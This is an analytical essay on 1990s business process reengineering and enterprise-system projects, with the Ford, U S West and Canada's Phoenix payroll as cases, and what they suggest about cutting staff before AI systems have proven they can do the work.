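# What the Reengineering Era Predicts About Premature Delegation of Work to AI

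## Reengineering, enterprise systems and the question they raise about AI

Business process reengineering was a management method that large companies in North America and Europe took up in the early 1990s. They redesigned processes such as paying suppliers or approving insurance policies from scratch around information technology, aiming for large gains in cost, speed or quality. Many also cut staff in those years, some before the redesigned work existed. From the late 1990s, a second wave of redesign came with enterprise systems, software packages that run many of an organisation's processes on one shared database, and some of those projects also cut staff too early. Companies are now handing work to AI systems, and some already give AI as the reason for job cuts. The reengineering years left cases, surveys and a long literature on firms that reorganised office work around a new technology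 and cut staff because they were relying on it, so they are a reasonable place to look for what happens when staff leave too soon.

### The idea

The term "reengineering" came from Michael Hammer, a computer scientist who gave up a professorship at MIT to work as a consultant. Art Kleiner's strategy+business column, *Revisiting Reengineering*, dates it to 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), Hammer found that the companies he advised were using computers to automate outdated processes when they could have been looking for better ones. In *Reengineering Work*, a Harvard Business Review article, Hammer (1990) argued that companies had spent heavily on computers and got little back because they had kept their old ways of working. He said they should discard these and design new ones that used what the technology could do.

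Davenport and Short (1990) reached a similar view the same summer in *The New Industrial Engineering*, based on research in nineteen companies, five of which they studied in detail. They defined a business process as a set of related tasks that together produce a defined outcome, and pointed out that a process normally crosses departments. Ordering goods, for instance, involves the person who needs them, the purchasing department and the supplier. Each department may have improved its own part while nobody looks after the whole. Three years later Hammer and the consultant James Champy published the bestseller *Reengineering the Corporation*. It defined reengineering as the "fundamental rethinking and radical redesign of business processes" to achieve dramatic improvements in cost, quality, service and speed (quoted in Balachandran, 1999, *Business Process Reengineering*).

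The founding texts differed on how to redesign work. Davenport and Short laid out five steps: set a business vision and objectives, pick the processes to change, understand and measure the existing process, work out what the technology could contribute, then design and prototype the new one. They considered cost reduction a legitimate aim but "insufficient in itself", because optimising for cost does not bring the other benefits. Hammer wrote that nobody could reengineer in small and cautious steps, and called reengineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result". In *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering*, his critic Paul Strassmann collected Hammer's more drastic statements, including that reengineering "means forgetting how work was done". Hammer's 1990 article also advised design teams to study the old process until they understood its purpose, but a manager who remembered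 only the slogan had little reason to keep the people who knew that process.

### Ford's accounts payable

The showpiece of reengineering was Ford's accounts payable department, which paid its suppliers. In the early 1980s, with the American car industry in a slump, the department employed more than 500 people in North America. Management thought tidier procedures and new computers could cut that by about 20 percent, to 400. Then it looked at Mazda, which Ford partly owned, and found that five people did the same job there. After allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its department was five times as big as it should have been.

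In the old process Hammer describes, the purchasing department wrote an order and sent a copy to accounts payable. When the goods arrived, the receiving staff sent accounts payable a second document, and the supplier sent a third, the invoice. A clerk compared 14 items of data across the three documents and issued payment if they agreed. Often they did not, and the department spent most of its time holding up payments, investigating the mismatches and producing more paperwork.

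Ford chose to prevent the mismatches rather than give the clerks better tools for investigating them. Under the new process, a buyer enters the order in an online database and sends no copy to anyone. When a shipment arrives, a clerk on the receiving dock checks the database for a corresponding open order. If there is one, the clerk accepts the goods and records the receipt; if not, the goods go back. The computer matches three items (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepares the cheque. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices, but at least one kept printing them for its own accounts and then threw them away.

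Hammer reports that headcount fell by 75 percent where Ford had installed this process. He gives only the percentage, which would leave about 125 people in a department of 500. Some details have changed in later retellings, such as Kleiner's description of Ford "acquiring" Mazda. Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, a study of what the word reengineering had come to mean, notes that Ford had done the redesign under total quality management, a programme of continuous improvement with strong employee participation, and that Hammer and Champy relabelled it afterwards. The best-known example of starting from a blank sheet therefore came from the more gradual approach that reengineering set out to replace.

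Ford set an ambitious headcount target before it had designed the new process, but the reduction Hammer reports is for places where that process was already running. The accounts payable clerks had kept Ford from paying for goods it had not ordered or received. The redesign moved this check to the receiving dock, before Ford accepted the goods, and made it simple enough for a computer and a receiving clerk to do. The accounts payable clerks' skill at resolving mismatches lost most of its value because few mismatches remained. Dock staff had to learn to use terminals and decide whether to accept a delivery, and buyers became responsible for entering the right data.

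Hammer generalized this into the principle that companies should build control into the process. He thought accountants, auditors and supervisors were checking other people's work because companies assumed workers could not be trusted to monitor themselves. He expected good design to make much of this checking unnecessary, as it did at Ford. But this approach works only as well as the built-in control, and a company that removes its checkers first has fewer people who can tell whether the control works.

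Another of Hammer's cases, the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, is closer to present uses of AI. The company used to pass each application through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, typically over 5 to 25 days. It gave the whole job to a single "case manager" supported by an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists so that people with limited experience can make sound decisions. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days, and the company eliminated 100 field office positions. It kept its senior underwriters and physicians as advisers on difficult cases, so it still had people who could judge the system's harder decisions.

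### How far it spread

According to Kleiner, a $50 billion consulting industry had grown up around reengineering by 1994. He gives no source or breakdown, so the number is best read as an order of magnitude. The statistic that later writers repeat most comes from a 1994 survey by CSC Index, the successor to a consulting firm Champy co-founded. Balachandran reports it as 69 percent of US companies having some reengineering initiative in place.

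The 69 percent is a share of the American firms in the survey's sample, not of US companies in general. American Banker's *Bigger is better in reengineering study finds* describes a CSC Index study of the state of reengineering, almost certainly the same one, that covered about 600 companies in North America and Europe, including 47 North American banks. CSC Index also had a commercial interest in the result. In an April 1994 bulletin, the market analysts at INPUT called the firm, with its focus on reengineering, a key driving force behind the growth of its parent, Computer Sciences Corporation.

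The respondents may also have meant different things by "reengineering". *A Word on "Reengineering"*, a section of the management handbook *Improving Performance*, criticises people for using the word for anything from a reorganisation to layoffs to the purchase of a computer system. Others doubted that reengineering was new. Strassmann (1995) argues in *The Roots Of Business Process Reengineering* that companies had practised it since the 1920s under the name of methods and procedures analysis.

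Even after these deductions, reengineering was clearly common among large firms. A 1996 Louis Harris survey, which Balachandran also cites, found that 60 percent of the companies surveyed had undertaken a formal project in the previous two years, mainly to cut costs. Bain & Company's *What's today's special at the consultants' cafe* puts usage at 64 percent in 1996 and 1997, when it was already declining, and ranks reengineering last among management tools for satisfaction. By that time, reengineering's founders had begun to apologise in public.

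The Harris finding on motive helps explain why many people came to hear "reengineering" as a polite word for downsizing, which means deliberately cutting the workforce whether or not the work has changed. Pruijt treats downsizing as one of four meanings of the term, and records a British reading of the initials BPR as "bastards planning redundancies". Redesign and downsizing often came together, but a company can do either without the other, and much of the evidence in later sections depends on which came first.

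### Enterprise systems

Ford had to devise its own process, but from the late 1990s companies could increasingly buy one as part of an enterprise system. This software, also called enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, runs many of an organisation's processes, such as payroll, orders, stock and accounts, on one shared database. Large suppliers included SAP, Oracle and PeopleSoft.

Davenport and Short's research illustrates the problem these packages addressed. At one manufacturer, procurement depended on a supplier database, a materials planning system and separate systems for accounts payable and receivable, all on different hardware with different data structures. Each department had built what suited it. Staff moved information from one system to the next by retyping it. An insurer in Hammer's article entered certain items as many as five times.

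In an enterprise system, the order, the receipt and the payment are linked records in the same database, and the rule for matching them is a setting in the software. The supplier has already designed a range of ways for a company to buy goods, close its books or pay its staff. The buyer chooses among them, loads its old data, trains its people and switches over on a set date. It can pay programmers to rewrite the package to fit its own habits, but that is expensive and makes later upgrades harder, so many companies redesigned their work to fit the software. In 2005, *Reengineering*, which Champy wrote with a fellow veteran of such projects, reported that the method had gone from fad to flop and back again, with some 61 percent of companies using it according to a recent survey.

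Moving to a single record also removed one way of catching errors. When departments kept separate records, a disagreement between two of them was a nuisance, but it was also a warning that somebody had made a mistake. With a single record, a wrong price entered by a buyer also appears in the receipt, the payment and the accounts, and only someone who knows roughly what the part should cost will notice.

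### Delegation and the capacity to check

Delegation means handing a task to a system or another party while staying responsible for the result. A taxpayer who hires an accountant to fill in a return, for example, still signs it and is responsible for it.

Premature delegation is handing work to a new system, and losing the people who could do or check that work, before the system has been shown to do it. Suppose a restaurant owner installs software that orders ingredients and in the same week dismisses the cook who used to order them. Even if the software turns out to work well, the delegation was premature, because the owner did not yet know that it would and had let go of the one person likely to spot a bad order. If the owner had kept the cook through a busy season, this would have been a trial.

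Oversight capacity is the number, skill, time and authority of the people who can detect and correct errors in delegated work. In a pharmacy, technicians fill prescriptions and a pharmacist checks them. The check depends on having a pharmacist on shift who can recognise a dangerous dose, has time to look at each bag and may refuse to hand it over. If the number of prescriptions doubles, the check gets worse, even with the same pharmacist. An organisation can therefore reduce its oversight capacity without dismissing any checkers, by giving them more to check.

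### The chain to test

The worry about AI is that managers will make anticipatory cuts, meaning job cuts based on what they expect the technology to do rather than on what it already does in their workplace. The people who leave would take their knowledge with them, leaving the organisation unable to check the new system's output and slow to repair any errors that come to light.

Most of this was in print by the mid-1990s. In the National Academies' *Corporate Reinvention in the Information Age*, a committee advising the US Army on information technology wrote that American companies had "downsized the work force, banking on success". When the projects failed, it wrote, the expertise to run the business had gone, quality suffered and the business began a downward spiral. The committee offered this as a warning and cited no case or measurement. Each step of such a coherent account needs checking,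 because a company whose project collapsed after layoffs may simply have bought bad software or already been in trouble.

Each link needs a different kind of evidence. Evidence for the expectation must show what managers believed and why. Davenport and Stoddard (1994), in *Reengineering*, judged that the popular literature relied "more heavily on hype than on research", which makes inflated hopes likely without showing that any particular firm acted on them. Evidence for the early cuts must show when they happened. Kleiner quotes Davenport on Pacific Bell, which announced 10,000 layoffs through reengineering when its process designs were still far from showing how many people the work would need.

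Lost knowledge is harder to observe. Much of it is tacit, the unwritten know-how that people gain by doing a job. Some of it is no longer needed. Ford, for example, had little further use for expertise in three-way mismatches. Evidence of a harmful loss therefore has to show costs or errors rising after experienced people leave or stop practising. Evidence that checking has weakened has to show that the remaining staff miss errors their predecessors would have caught, not only that they are fewer or busier.

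The harm done by a mistaken cut depends on how quickly the firm can reverse it. If the firm can hire its old clerks back within a month, the mistake is expensive and embarrassing. But if they have retired, and the firm has stopped hiring the beginners who would have learned from them, it has to train replacements from the start, with nobody left who remembers how to do the job.

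## Why job cuts ran ahead of the redesigned work

Pacific Bell, the main telephone company in California, announced 10,000 layoffs around 1994, before anyone could tell from its process designs how many people the work would need. Thomas Davenport, one of the three founders of reengineering, was consulting for the company at the time and told Kleiner he had known how unfinished the designs were.

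The episode is a good model of an anticipatory cut because the company had a headcount target before it had the information to justify one. An imaginary order office shows the problem. It handles a million orders a year, and its designers expect a clerk on the new system to spend six minutes on a routine order and an hour on one that goes wrong. Each clerk works about 1,600 hours a year. If 5 percent of orders go wrong, the office needs 91 people. If 10 percent do, it needs 119, almost a third more. Until a company has run the new process on real orders long enough to learn its error rate, its headcount target is largely a guess.

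Pacific Bell took a more careful approach when it redesigned how it set up Centrex, a service that gives a business its own switchboard functions from the telephone company's exchange. *The Reality of Business Reengineering*, by Stoddard, Jarvenpaa and Littlejohn, describes how the project succeeded through gradual steps that relied on front-line staff. Reengineering was popularly seen as a clean-slate redesign imposed from the top.

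The account of the layoffs rests on the recollection of one consultant, Davenport, published about six years later, when he had good reason to distance himself from them. It also covers only the announcement, and a company can announce 10,000 departures and then let people go slowly as the designs mature. U S West, another regional telephone company, did lose staff before its new system worked. Still, Davenport was in a position to know, and his account fits what else is known about why executives wanted a number for job cuts early.

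### Headcount is easy to count

Kleiner writes that executives wanted results, and staff reductions were the easiest way to measure them. The savings could be estimated by multiplying the number of jobs cut by an average salary. The benefits of a redesigned process are harder to see and take longer to arrive, since several departments have to agree on the process, programmers have to build the software and staff have to learn it. Hammer held that a reengineering effort should in principle take less than a year. In practice, Kleiner writes, companies generally handed the design to outside experts and information technologists with instructions to cut costs, above all payroll, so job cuts were part of the assignment before anyone had studied the work.

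Financial deadlines added to the hurry. According to another strategy+business article, the real goals were often higher earnings or a higher share price within two or three years, and many companies went through several rounds of layoffs. The same article credits reengineering with large and indisputable gains. One gasoline retailer, like Ford, reduced staff by changing how the work was done. It moved to a single process that crossed departments, and cut both the time and the staff needed to develop a service station by two-thirds.

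strategy+business' *Don't Reengineer. Realign*, about a later round of cuts at firms such as Dell and Cisco, points out that announcing a layoff is easy and that the hard part is deciding which positions to eliminate. A company that announces first has to do the hard part under a public commitment, and its designers end up looking for a process that fits the number.

The commitment also makes mistakes harder to admit. Kleiner compares a redesigned company to new software, where finding and removing errors is half the work. Hammer sometimes said that companies should go back and fix problems, but he insisted far more forcefully that reengineering was all or nothing, and Kleiner thinks this left neither time nor attention for fixing errors. He describes enormous pressure at many sites to pretend the errors did not exist. Announcing layoffs must have made this worse, because a manager who reported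 that the new process failed too often would also be admitting that the company still needed the people it had said it would dismiss.

### What the success stories left out

Before reengineering had a name, consultants at the Index Group, later CSC Index, were collecting anecdotes about redesigned work, and these became the basis of a new consulting practice. By August 1993, Hammer and Champy's book had 250,000 copies in print and most major consulting firms had added reengineering to their services, according to CNN Money (1993). INPUT's *CSC Index* (1994) describes many of the firm's competitors as still hurrying to build expertise.

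Consultants' collections of cases favor successes, since consultants have little reason to sell the cases that failed. They also tend to lose the order of events. A short account of Ford mentions the 75 percent cut in staff but leaves out the working database and the new check that came first. A manager who hears that version can easily mistake the cut for the method.

Some of the savings in the stories had not happened yet. Pruijt points to Bell Atlantic, another telephone company, which Hammer and Champy present as a model in their book. The company first had teams connect customers to their chosen long-distance carrier, and the next step was to replace each team with one worker supported by new technology. In the last step, which was still only planned, customers would do the job themselves. The company expected its labour cost to fall by 93 percent. Lyle Spencer promised "50 percent to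 90 percent" reductions in cost and headcount in the subtitle of his 1995 book on reengineering human resources.

Hammer and Champy told interviewers that reengineering was not downsizing, but that companies had to accept downsizing if it resulted. Hammer did not sound worried about cuts at the time. He said in the CNN Money article that to succeed at reengineering, "you have to be a visionary, a motivator ..." In January 1994 the trade paper Computerworld quoted him comparing reengineering to taking an axe and a machine gun to the existing organisation.

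### The theory of management fashion

Executives have to want the methods that consultants supply, and Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar at Columbia University, offered an influential account of why they do. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), he objected that most research on the spread of innovations assumed that they benefit the organisations that adopt them, which cannot explain why inefficient practices spread or why companies reject efficient ones. He argued that the processes that spread good practices may operate alongside others that spread bad ones.

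*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996), the fuller version of the theory, defines a management fashion as a "relatively transitory collective belief" that some technique is at the forefront of rational management progress. Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools spread the belief, and Abrahamson calls them "fashion setters."

Demand for management fashions arises because shareholders, employees and others expect managers to use the most efficient means to important ends, and expect those means to keep improving. Often nobody can tell which means is the most efficient, so managers have to look efficient and up to date, which they can do by using techniques that other people already believe in. The belief cannot last, because a technique that everybody has used for ten years no longer looks like progress.

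Abrahamson describes four steps on the supply side. Somebody creates a technique, and fashion setters select it from the many on offer, build an argument for it, and spread that argument. They usually dramatise a gap in performance, frighten managers about the consequences of ignoring the technique, and generalise from a few successful companies to all companies. Reengineering fits this pattern closely, with Mazda's five clerks illustrating the gap and Ford as the successful company.

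His main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. He cites an estimate that 90 percent of the Fortune 500 adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. A later survey found that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 firms that adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987. Reengineering rose and fell less steeply. Bain's surveys put its use at 67 percent of respondents in 1993 and 78 percent in 1995, before the decline to 64 percent. Satisfaction fell sharply in 1995, the year use peaked. Part of the reason may be delay, since a company can hardly abandon a large project in the year it begins to disappoint, but new adopters seem to have followed the method's reputation more than its results.

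Downsizing may also have spread by bandwagon, with each adoption putting more pressure on the remaining firms. The abstract of *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* gives it as an example of a practice likely to spread this way because its gains are hard to quantify. A company can easily count the jobs it has cut, but it is much harder to find out whether it is better off without them.

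Abrahamson thought managers adopt new techniques partly because technical and economic change opens real gaps in performance that they want help closing, not simply because they are gullible.

### What adopters gained

If fashion matters, companies should gain something from adopting a popular technique even when it does not improve their results. Staw and Epstein (2000) tested this in *What Bandwagons Bring*, using 100 of the largest American industrial corporations in 25 industries. They studied quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment, which were all popular at the time. They did not study reengineering, so their findings apply to it only by analogy.

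They measured each firm's connection with the techniques in three ways. They counted newspaper and magazine articles that mentioned the company together with one of the techniques, adjusting for the company's size. They also calculated what share of the company's press coverage these articles made up, which is harder to inflate through general publicity. Finally, they used two other researchers' judgments, based on interviews with the firm's managers, of whether it had seriously implemented total quality management. Those researchers judged that 36 of the 100 firms had.

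Financial performance was a single measure combining returns on assets, equity and sales. Reputation scores came from Fortune's annual survey, in which executives and financial analysts rate companies in industries they know. Pay was the chief executive's salary and bonus, with long-term compensation such as stock options counted separately.

Staw and Epstein found that neither being linked to the techniques in the press nor implementing total quality management had a significant effect on changes in financial performance over three, four or five years. The only significant results, over a one-year interval, were negative. But companies linked to the techniques were more admired, and raters thought them more innovative and better managed, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for size, financial performance and earlier reputation. Firms that had implemented total quality management gained about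 a third of a point in reputation between 1991 and 1995 compared with the others, where the average score was 6.7 and most firms were within a point of it. Press coverage raised reputation further, beyond the effect of implementation. The techniques had no significant effect on more specific ratings such as financial soundness, where raters had figures to check.

Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose with their companies' association with the techniques, but their long-term compensation did not. Staw and Epstein suggest that long-term pay usually depends on meeting performance goals, while boards base salary and bonus partly on their confidence in the chief executive. They could not tell whether executives adopted the techniques to get these rewards. They also concede that data on individual plants, or on defects and customer satisfaction, might have shown benefits that don't appear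 in company-wide profits.

*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) covers 109 large companies and eight innovations, including reengineering and enterprise systems, using data from the 1990s and early 2000s. Companies that the press mentioned alongside a fashionable technology had better reputations the next year, even if they had not invested in it. For every million dollars a company invested, its chief executive typically earned about $45,000 more the following year, regardless of how the company performed. Companies that invested more than their peers performed worse the next year but better by the third. Wang pooled the eight technologies, so these results cannot be attributed to reengineering in particular.

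The rewards for adoption therefore came within about a year, while any gains in performance took longer. In the meantime, an executive has few visible signs of progress to offer, and a layoff is one of them. The link to layoffs is an inference, because neither study counted them.

### Layoffs and reengineering in 1993

The figures that people quote to connect reengineering with mass layoffs have no known source. Heaton, in *The Reengineering Is Coming*, writes that large American firms announced roughly 600,000 layoffs in 1993, a quarter more than the year before, and that 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings were at companies pursuing reengineering. He gives no source for either figure, though he footnotes the claims before and after them, and neither figure appears in Kleiner's column, which he cites just before.

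The total is at least plausible. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 677,795 announced job cuts in 1998, the highest figure of the decade according to Workforce.

Of the 25 companies that cut the most jobs, 18 were reengineering. That is 72 percent, which is within the range of estimates for large companies in general. Balachandran gives the CSC Index figure of 69 percent, Bain's figure for 1993 is 67 percent, and a vendor's survey quoted in PMI's *Reengineering increases productivity and empowers employees* puts it at 83 percent of the Fortune 500. At those rates, 25 large companies picked at random would include between 17 and 21 that were reengineering, so 18 is what one would expect if reengineering had nothing to do with which companies cut the most jobs.

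Layoffs were just as common as reengineering. The Scientist's *Downsizing Is A Routine Occurrence In Today's Competitive Marketplace* reports a 1994 American Management Association survey in which 72 percent of the responding companies had downsized in at least one year since January 1989. On average, two-thirds of the firms that cut jobs in one year did so again in the next. When most large firms are both reengineering and cutting jobs, the overlap is very weak evidence that one caused the other.

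Several of the biggest cuts had explanations other than reengineering. Fortune (2015) attributes IBM's July 1993 cut of 60,000 jobs to the decline of its mainframe business as customers moved to personal computers and networks. Boeing's 1993 annual report, quoted in Time's sardonic guide to that year's corporate prose, attributed its 28,000 layoffs to a "market downturn". The same guide gives a lower figure for IBM, 35,000 layoffs.

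Companies could also label ordinary job cuts "reengineering." *The hiatus of re-engineering* (Kippenberger, 1998) describes reengineering as having become an excuse for job losses. If that was common, some "reengineering layoffs" involved no redesign at all, and companies made them to shrink the payroll.

### The founders' regrets

From 1995 the three founders apologised in public. Hammer admitted error in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, Champy wrote an article for the magazine Across the Board, and Davenport wrote a cover story for the first issue of Fast Company. According to Kleiner, all three said essentially that they had forgotten about people in their enthusiasm for radical change. Heaton quotes Hammer as saying that he "wasn't smart enough" about this and had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension". Davenport said the last thing he would have imagined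 was people losing their jobs because of his ideas.

The apologies are limited evidence about premature cuts. They mostly concern how companies treated their staff, not whether they cut jobs before the new process worked. Only Davenport's recollection of Pacific Bell is about the timing. The founders also did not give up on reengineering. Hammer told Kleiner that the opportunity was "not entirely lost yet".

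Kleiner argues that the founders of reengineering had examples but no theory of why some process designs work and others fail. Without a theory, they could not show that cutting staff by default would fail, so they could only call it morally wrong. An executive with a quarterly target could dismiss that objection more easily than a calculation showing that orders would pile up.

### Would these companies have cut anyway?

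Many of these companies were in trouble. Regulators were opening telephone markets to competition, and IBM was losing customers for its main product. The Christian Science Monitor's *Companies Continue Layoffs, Even As Economy Pulls Out of Doldrums* reported in early 1994 that middle managers were losing their jobs amid restructuring and a new wave of mergers. Job cuts reached their 1998 record in a booming economy, when reengineering was already in decline, so American companies did not need it to cut jobs. On this view, companies used the language of reengineering to describe layoffs that competition had already made necessary.

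This probably mostly explains the total number of layoffs, but not their timing. A company can learn from its competition how much money it has to save, but not whether the remaining staff will be able to do the work. Reengineering gave executives a reason to believe that they would, and so to treat a cut as safe before anyone had tried the new process. Some companies may have made cuts without needing that belief. A company short of cash that knowingly accepts slower service in return for a smaller payroll is making a sacrifice, not delegating work prematurely.

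Dates alone can't show which of these happened, because a desperate company also cuts early. A better test would compare companies under similar pressure that adopted reengineering at different times, such as regional telephone companies facing the same new competitors. If the method had an effect of its own, the early adopters should have cut sooner or deeper than the others. The comparison would have to adjust for earlier profits, since the companies in the worst trouble may have been the first to hire consultants.

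It would also help to know where in the company the cuts fell. Cuts made in expectation of redesigned work should be concentrated in the processes due for redesign, while cuts made only to save money would be spread across departments that nobody planned to change. Internal papers could show whether managers set the number of cuts by estimating the workload or by dividing a savings target by the average salary. Researchers can also ask executives directly, as some surveys of firms cutting jobs for AI now do. After the cuts, a company that had shrunk because it lost customers would have little reason to want its old staff back, while one that had counted on a process that did not work would soon be paying for overtime, contractors or rehiring.

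## Two cases in which staff left before the system worked

In 1995 U S West, the local telephone company for fourteen western and midwestern states, was paying for overtime, contractors and new staff while paying thousands of employees to leave. By 2015 the Canadian government had moved the payroll work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre, but many of the people who knew how to do that work had not moved with it. The government then switched to software that could not pay people correctly. Investigations by public bodies provide dates and numbers for both cases that are missing for Pacific Bell.

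### U S West's plan

U S West announced in September 1993 that it would cut 9,000 jobs over three years and move the work of 560 small offices into 26 large centres. According to American Banker's *U S West Communications to trim 9,000 jobs, make accounting switch*, Gary Ames, who ran the telephone subsidiary, said the purpose was better customer service and the job losses were a painful side effect of competition. A Standard & Poor's analyst called it "aggressive cost-cutting", though he added that the company really was changing how it ran its operations.

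The company took an $880 million charge for the programme. U S West Communications' *Form 10-K* for 1995, its annual report to the American securities regulator, divides this into $360 million for computer systems, $255 million for severance and related costs, $130 million for buildings, and the rest for relocating and retraining people. The new systems would let a clerk see during a call whether a line was available, and would find network faults before customers noticed them. Until the new systems were ready, staff had to transfer work manually between older single-purpose systems.

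By the end of 1995, U S West had spent 89 percent of the money for buildings and 69 percent of the money for systems, and 4,505 people had left, 45 percent of the planned total. It had nearly finished merging the offices but was still building the software meant to make the merged offices efficient. It had also switched from building new systems to adding functions to the old ones. The share of planned departures completed was smaller than the share of the systems budget spent, but spending can overstate progress, and the company gave revised delivery dates for systems as one reason the programme was late.

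When U S West merged its offices, about 1,000 employees whom it had expected to move to the new centres chose to leave or take other jobs in the company, and it had to replace them. This raised the planned number of departures from 9,000 to 10,000 and added $30 million to severance costs, without eliminating any more jobs.

### The backlog and the new hires

In October 1994, 5,100 U S West customers had been waiting more than 30 days for new telephone service. The Spokesman-Review's *Us West Boosting Work Force To Silence Critics*, an Associated Press story from February 1995, reports that some had waited months or years, while others got only busy signals when they called the business offices. The company ordered overtime and added $41 million to its construction budget. By the end of the year it had cut the number waiting to 1,797.

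That February it announced about 1,300 hires for its residential business. About 615 were additional jobs and 700 were to fill vacancies, so the company had been operating with fewer staff than its own plan called for. A spokesman said the programme to cut 9,000 jobs would go ahead unchanged and some of the new jobs would be temporary.

U S West Communications reported adding about 2,800 employees in 1995, including some transfers from sister companies, while 2,325 left under the programme. Overtime and contract labour for customer service cost about $178 million more than in 1994. That increase was almost half of the roughly $400 million a year the company expected to save once the programme was finished. The company then postponed most of the remaining cuts, reducing the departures planned for 1996 from 2,600 to 1,000 and moving 4,495 into 1997.

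### How much growth explains

U S West blamed the backlog on unprecedented growth that it had failed to anticipate. The region was growing. *Dial "M" for Monopoly*, a 1996 article in the Denver weekly Westword, counts seven of the ten fastest-growing American states in the company's territory. U S West's *Form 8-K* (1994) on its second-quarter results reports a record increase of 516,000 lines in a year.

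That record was an increase of 3.8 percent, and the company was shrinking its workforce at the same time. Its telephone business had 50,783 employees in June 1993. According to the Deseret News' *US West Inc. to lay off 450 workers by mid-March*, it had 47,493 by the end of 1994, which was 6.5 percent fewer. The number of lines rose by about 6 percent over the same eighteen months, so each employee had about 302 lines to serve instead of 266, or 13 percent more. Slightly more than half of that increase came from the smaller workforce and the rest from growth in lines.

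Telephone companies normally expected each employee to serve more lines every year. Keefe and Batt (1997), in *The United States*, a chapter on the American telecommunications industry, put the industry's labour productivity growth at 3.5 to 4 percent a year after the breakup of AT&T in 1984. At that rate, a constant workforce could roughly have kept up with U S West's growth. But U S West was losing staff and needed its new systems to make up the difference, and those systems were not finished.

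Lines per employee is a crude measure that probably understates the effect of growth, because a new line takes far more work than an existing one, particularly where the street has no spare cable. Installations of second lines, which households were adding for uses such as the internet, rose by more than a quarter in 1995. Still, U S West was publicising its record growth in July 1994, three months before the count of 5,100 waiting customers. Demand forecasts are often wrong by a few percent, and a company with some spare staff can absorb the error.

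Comparisons with other places also weaken the company's explanation. In 1996 a spokeswoman for the Washington state regulator told Westword that 21 other local telephone companies in the state had not had the same problems, though some may have served slower-growing areas. Iowa had similar delays even though it was growing much more slowly than Colorado or Washington, according to Westword's *Bells Are Ringing* (1999).

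But the job cuts announced in 1993 cannot explain all the service problems either, because service was already getting worse. The Washington regulator found that it had deteriorated since 1991, and the Oregon regulator dated the problems there from January 1992. Earlier cuts may have contributed. U S West was still paying for a 1991 restructuring in 1994, and Keefe and Batt calculate that the regional telephone companies cut employment in their regulated businesses by 28 percent between 1984 and 1992.

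The company was also short of equipment, and hiring more clerks does not shorten a customer's wait when the street has no free cable. After hearing 52 expert witnesses, the Washington regulator concluded that the trouble with installations and repairs was caused "in part by lack of facilities and in part by restructuring and downsizing". It did not estimate how much each contributed. The finding appears in Justice Guy's 1997 opinion for the state Supreme Court in *US West v. Utilities and Transp. Com'n*.

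Lack of equipment was probably a bigger factor in the later years. Westword reports that U S West cut its spending on additional cable and wire in Colorado from $26.2 million in 1996 to $10.9 million in 1998, although demand was rising. Regulators and consumer advocates suspected that the company was moving money into internet services to attract a buyer. The backlog of 1994 is therefore better evidence about premature job cuts than the complaints of 1998 and 1999.

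### What the regulators did

In February 1995, the month of the hiring announcement, U S West asked Washington State's regulator to let it raise its rates by about $204 million a year. The regulator instead ordered it to cut them by about $91.5 million. It also set the company's permitted profit at the low end of the reasonable range until service improved, and barred it from charging customers for certain management bonuses. Guy recounts that under the bonus rules, good financial results could fully offset a complete failure on customer service. The court upheld the order in December 1997.

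Oregon had given U S West more freedom over prices on condition that it kept service at its 1991 level. The state's Public Utility Commission ended this arrangement eight months early, in May 1996, because the company had not met that condition. A year later, the commission's *Order No. 97-171* (1997) required U S West to refund $102 million to customers. Most of the refund was for rates that had been higher than costs justified, so it was not simply a fine for bad service. The order also describes an executive bonus plan that included "Reengineering Benefits" as a goal.

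Colorado came closest to a fine when U S West settled a 1994 investigation by paying $5.3 million in reparations for breaking service rules between 1993 and 1995. By July 1999 the state had opened a second formal investigation, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Connections* (1999). Local phone companies had to repair 85 percent of lost service within 24 hours, and 53 of U S West's 163 local exchange areas missed that standard in every month of 1998. The company later owed customers at least $6.9 million for its performance in 1999, according to the commission's *Colorado PUC Connections Newsletter* (2000).

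The $5.3 million in penalties was less than half a percent of the telephone subsidiary's 1995 profit of $1.2 billion. The company expected to save $400 million a year, so the penalties gave it little reason to slow its cuts, and the overtime bill did more to change its schedule.

### Phoenix: the staff moved first

Canada's federal government pays about 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. In 2009 it began an initiative to replace its 40-year-old payroll software and move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Until then, each department had its own pay advisors, specialists who process pay, answer employees' questions and correct errors. The other 55 departments and agencies kept their advisors, about 800 in all. IBM adapted a commercial package, PeopleSoft, to make the new software, which was called Phoenix.

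Under the old arrangement, the software was failing and pay advisors were leaving faster than other staff, according to Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study the government commissioned in 2017. The work was also unusually complicated, because more than 80 collective agreements had produced over 80,000 pay rules and an advisor had to know which ones applied to a given employee.

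The government planned to eliminate about 1,200 advisor positions and replace them with 550 at Miramichi, of which 460 were for pay advisors. It expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year. Most of the saving depended on how many employee files each advisor could handle. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), advisors in the departments had handled 184 files each on average. The government expected each advisor to handle 200 after the move and at least 400 with Phoenix.

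| Stage | Files per advisor | Capacity of 460 advisors | Files assigned to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the centre with the old software | 200 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| Actual performance, July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 | 92,000 |
| Plan with Phoenix, 2016 | 400 | 184,000 | 184,000 |

Advisors at Miramichi handled about 150 files each, fewer than advisors in the departments had handled before. The auditors attributed this largely to a lack of training and experience, because many of the departments' advisors had not moved to Miramichi and many of those at the centre were new to the job. The centre therefore lacked the capacity for 23,000 of its files before Phoenix arrived. The executives running the project knew this in July 2015. They did not hire more advisors or lower the target, and in 2016 they transferred the other 92,000 files as planned.

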